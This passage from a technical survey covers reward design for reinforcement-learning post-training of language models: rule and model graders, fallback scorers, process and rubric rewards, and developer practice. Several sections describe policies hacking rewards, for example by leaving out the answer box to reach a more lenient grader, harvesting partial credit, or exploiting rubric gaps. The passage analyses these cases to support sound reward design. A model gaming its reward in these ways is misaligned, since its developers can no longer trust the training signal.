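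The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions, whereas an earlier system, Sparrow, used more than 14,000 annotated conversations. But the grader had to be large to be accurate. Averaged over the propositions, the accuracy of the four graders, from smallest to largest, was 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%.

Mu and colleagues measured the trained policies with an F1 score that combines safety with usefulness, so refusing everything doesn't score well. The policy trained with the rules reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. The rules added only 1.3 points to the helpfulness-only result. Much of the 5.4-point gap between the rule-trained and human-feedback policies comes from the latter refusing harmless requests, since Mu and colleagues report that the two methods were about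 equally safe.

### Overriding a process score

An override lets a learned scorer give partial credit but stops it from ranking a wrong answer above a correct one. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) built one for a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives 67 pairs from one factor and 51 from the other. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118.

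A 32-billion-parameter language model checked each response for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 points. The later steps earned more so that the policy wouldn't settle for the easy ones. A program then read the final answer and set the reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is 117} \\ 0.6 & \text{if the answer is 118} \\ \text{milestone score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

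A response lost 0.3 points if it kept repeating steps without reaching the right answer, and 0.5 if it left out the box around the answer, though the total couldn't fall below zero. A response that reached the first three milestones and then repeated them would earn nothing.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the answer check alone, and 92.2% after training with the combined reward. This is strong evidence that partial credit can help when correct answers are rare, but the case is artificial because the researchers trained and tested on the same problem and wrote its milestones by hand, which developers can't do for thousands of problems.

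The experiment also shows how training on such a reward can stall. Another version of the model, which the researchers had first trained to avoid the answer, climbed to an average reward of about 0.6 but never solved the problem. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most a response can earn without the correct answer, so the model may just have been collecting all the partial credit.

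An override misses the same errors as the rule that triggers it. Any response ending in 117 earns 1 point, even if the milestone checker found no valid step.

### When a rule can't read the answer

A common fallback is to send a response to a model when the answer matcher can't parse it. Using the model to check all the matcher's rejections could recover most of the correct answers it misses. If Huang and colleagues' figures for the average matcher and the best specialised verifier carried over to one system, recall would rise from 86% to about 98%. If 500 of 1,000 responses were correct, the system would accept about 60 more correct responses and 7 more wrong ones.

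When a model scores answers that the rule can't parse, its scores should use the same scale as the rule's. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes a verifier that can give either a yes-or-no verdict or a "soft" score between 0 and 1, the probability of its first output token. Suppose the rule gives two correct answers 1 point each and a wrong answer 0, and the model gives a third correct answer 0.7. The first two correct answers get advantages of 0.80, while the third gets 0.06 only because the rule couldn't parse it. A yes-or-no verdict would treat all three correct answers equally.

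It also matters what triggers the fallback. If the reward model scores only the answers that the rule can't parse, it won't help with correct answers that the rule parses but rejects. And if the model is more lenient than the rule, a policy can get more reward by leaving out the box around its final answer, so that the rule fails and the model scores the answer instead. If the model scores every answer the rule rejects, it can catch the rule's mistakes, but it also scores all the wrong answers, which gives the policy more chances to get one accepted.

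### A silent switch within one group

Falling back from a reward model to a rule can do more damage than the reverse. Suppose a reward model scores the responses to a prompt, and a program uses an answer check instead whenever the reward model times out. In a group of three responses, the reward model scores two wrong ones and times out on the correct one.

| Response | Scorer | Reward | Advantage |
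|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | Reward model | 3.2 | 0.86 |
| B, wrong | Reward model | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| C, correct | Fallback rule | 1 | −1.40 |

C got the maximum score from the rule, but the update makes C less likely. If the rule had scored all three, C's advantage would have been 1.41. The program reports no error, and the average reward looks normal.

The mistake can also favour responses that cause the scorer to fail. If the reward model's scores are around −2, even a zero from the rule is the best reward in the group. If long responses are the ones that time out, the policy then learns to write longer ones.

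Three precautions follow from the advantage formula, although they are a matter of arithmetic and not experimental findings.

The same scorer should score every response in a group, because advantages depend on differences between rewards, and those differences are meaningful only if the rewards measure the same thing. If the scorer fails on one response, the program should score the whole group with the fallback or skip the group. A matcher and a model that both return 1 or 0 for correctness can count as one scorer if every response goes through the same procedure.

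Dropping only the failed response can bias training, because failures may depend on length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar bias when hardware faults interrupt the sampling of responses. If the program restarts each interrupted response from scratch, short responses are more likely to finish uninterrupted, and the policy learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's program avoids this by saving every token as the model generates it and resuming interrupted responses where they stopped.

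**Matched scales.** Even when each group uses a single scorer, rewards in different groups can be on different scales. GRPO corrects for this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits that division, so a group whose reward-model scores differ by 4 points affects the update four times as strongly as one whose rule scores differ by 1. With PPO, if the value model has learned to predict rewards near 3, a correct answer that receives a fallback reward of 1 would get a negative advantage.

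The program should record which scorer produced each reward and why. If a tenth of the groups move from a reward model that averages 3 points to a rule that averages 0.5, the overall average falls by 0.25 even if the policy hasn't changed. A fallback rate that rises during training may mean that the policy has learned to trigger the fallback.

### VeriGate: step scores only when every answer fails

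*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a fallback that follows the first precaution by design. If a group contains both correct and wrong responses, training uses only the answer check, as in ordinary GRPO. If every response is wrong, all the advantages would be zero, so the method switches the whole group to a process reward model (PRM). If every response is correct, the method does nothing.

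Let $r_{i,k}$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of response $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. Like the step-level GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the method adds up the scores from each step onwards, but it standardises these totals instead of the separate scores:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the totals in the group, and every token in step $j$ gets the advantage $A_{i,j}$.

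The fallback operates often. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH dataset and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of ordinary GRPO only reduced these shares to 39.9% and 78.2%.

Agrawal and colleagues report that the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also found less reward hacking than when an aggregated PRM score replaced the answer check. With that replacement, the PRM score rose while correctness stayed flat. The answer check still limits the policy, because the method returns to it for any prompt where the policy gives at least one correct and one wrong answer.

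They prove that adding the same amount to all the totals in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They present this as protection against a common kind of reward hacking. But GRPO has the same property when a PRM gives one score to each whole response, so the property can't explain why this method resists hacking better.

The proof also doesn't cover padding. Suppose one wrong response has two steps and another has five, and the PRM gives each step 0.5. The first step gets an advantage of −0.41 in the short response and 1.74 in the long one, only because more steps follow it in the long one.

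The fallback also uses the PRM where it is least reliable. In the paper's measurements, PRM scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low. The policy is also most likely to fail every time on the hardest prompts.

### Rubric-based rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt. Some criteria are exact enough for a program to check, while others need a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes each rubric from the question and a reference answer. It gives every criterion a weight and labels it essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

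During training, a language model usually decides whether the response meets each criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, then takes a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r\,s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here $s_r(y)$ is the judge's score for criterion $r$. The method adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and sufficient use of search, so it combines learned judgements with other checks.

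A weighted average lets a response make up for missing an essential point. Suppose the rubric for a medical question has one essential criterion worth 5 points (telling the user to seek emergency care), three important ones worth 3 each and an optional one worth 1. A response that meets everything except the essential criterion scores 10/15, or 0.67, while one that meets only the essential criterion and one important criterion scores 8/15, or 0.53. Gating the score on the essential criterion would rank the second response higher, as it should be.

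*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) splits grading between a model and a program. For a checkable criterion, the model only extracts the relevant value from the response, and the program decides whether that value is correct. The model gives credit itself only on the vaguer criteria.

The researchers also train this grader by reinforcement learning. Several leading models score sample responses, and the median score for each criterion becomes the reference. A program rewards the grader for valid formatting and for matching the reference values and credits. This makes the grader agree more with those models, but it may learn mistakes most of them share.

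Rubrics are still proxies, so a policy can exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of this exploitation. The judge may accept a response that doesn't meet a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. A better judge helps only with the first problem. To tell the two apart, the researchers compare the training judge with a panel of models from other families. They also propose a warning signal, computed from the policy's token probabilities, that tracks the panel's scores closely enough to suggest when to stop training.

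Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so a length penalty can be useful alongside the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) limits responses to 8,192 tokens and penalizes those over 4,096 in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 points at the limit. It leaves this penalty out of the validation scores used to track progress.

### Current practice

Technical reports from three developers show how the scorers used for tasks that rules can't check have changed, while the use of rules has stayed much the same.

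| Model | Tasks that a rule can check | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Answer matching, test cases | Reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Answer matching, test cases | Helpfulness and safety reward models |
| Qwen3 (May 2025) | Rules | Model with a reference answer, or preference reward model |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Answer checks, test suites | The model ranks its own responses using rubrics |
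| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules, test cases | The model judges responses using rubrics |

All five use routing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model's developers used rules wherever possible because rules are hard to manipulate. When a free-form question had a known correct answer, the reward model checked the response against it. It scored creative writing from the prompt and response alone.

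The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar division for more than 20 tasks. One reason it gives for using a model with a reference answer is that strict rules can reject correct answers. As with R1, training on checkable problems came first. That stage used only 3,995 problems, and the largest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.

Moonshot AI combined programs and models within single tasks too when training Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), a program checked whether responses followed instructions such as length limits, and a language model judged whether they followed instructions that needed interpretation. The developers also checked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

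For open-ended requests, K2 acted as its own critic, comparing its responses in pairs using several sets of rubrics, one of which was meant to prevent reward hacking. The developers kept updating the critic during training, using responses to problems with checkable answers. Learning to recognise a correct proof might make a model a better judge of essays, but the report's description of the method doesn't include a test of this. The policy update subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so differences in reward scale between tasks would affect training.

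DeepSeek-V4's developers no longer use scalar reward models. They train the policy itself to judge responses against rubrics, and they claim that this gives robust scores with few human labels. However, a network that judges its own responses may fail to detect its own errors. The description of the method in *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't include a comparison with a separate judge.

An experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives some support for replacing scalar models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat requests using three scorers of about the same size. One scorer, the generative judge, was Qwen3-8B itself, instructed to grade.

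| Scorer | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1 | 65.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| Athene (scalar) | 70.9 | 71.2 | 25.4 | 57.9 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 68.6 | 72.3 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (generative) | 71.4 | 77.1 | 32.7 | 61.9 |

The generative judge produced the best policy in every column. Its lead over Athene on AlpacaEval shrinks from 5.9 points to 0.5 after the adjustment for length, so much of that lead may come from longer answers. Both benchmarks also use language models as judges, which may share the generative judge's preferences.

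DeepSeek has changed how it combines skills as well as how it scores them. V4's developers replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. They trained specialists separately for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own rewards. The final model then wrote its own responses and learned to match the specialists' token probabilities, by minimising

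$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. More than ten specialists took part.

At this stage, the specialists pass on token probabilities instead of rewards, so answer checks and rubric scores don't have to be on the same scale. The developers still have to choose the weights. A specialist that learned to exploit its reward may also pass on that behaviour, because the final model is trained to imitate the specialist without any reward as a check.
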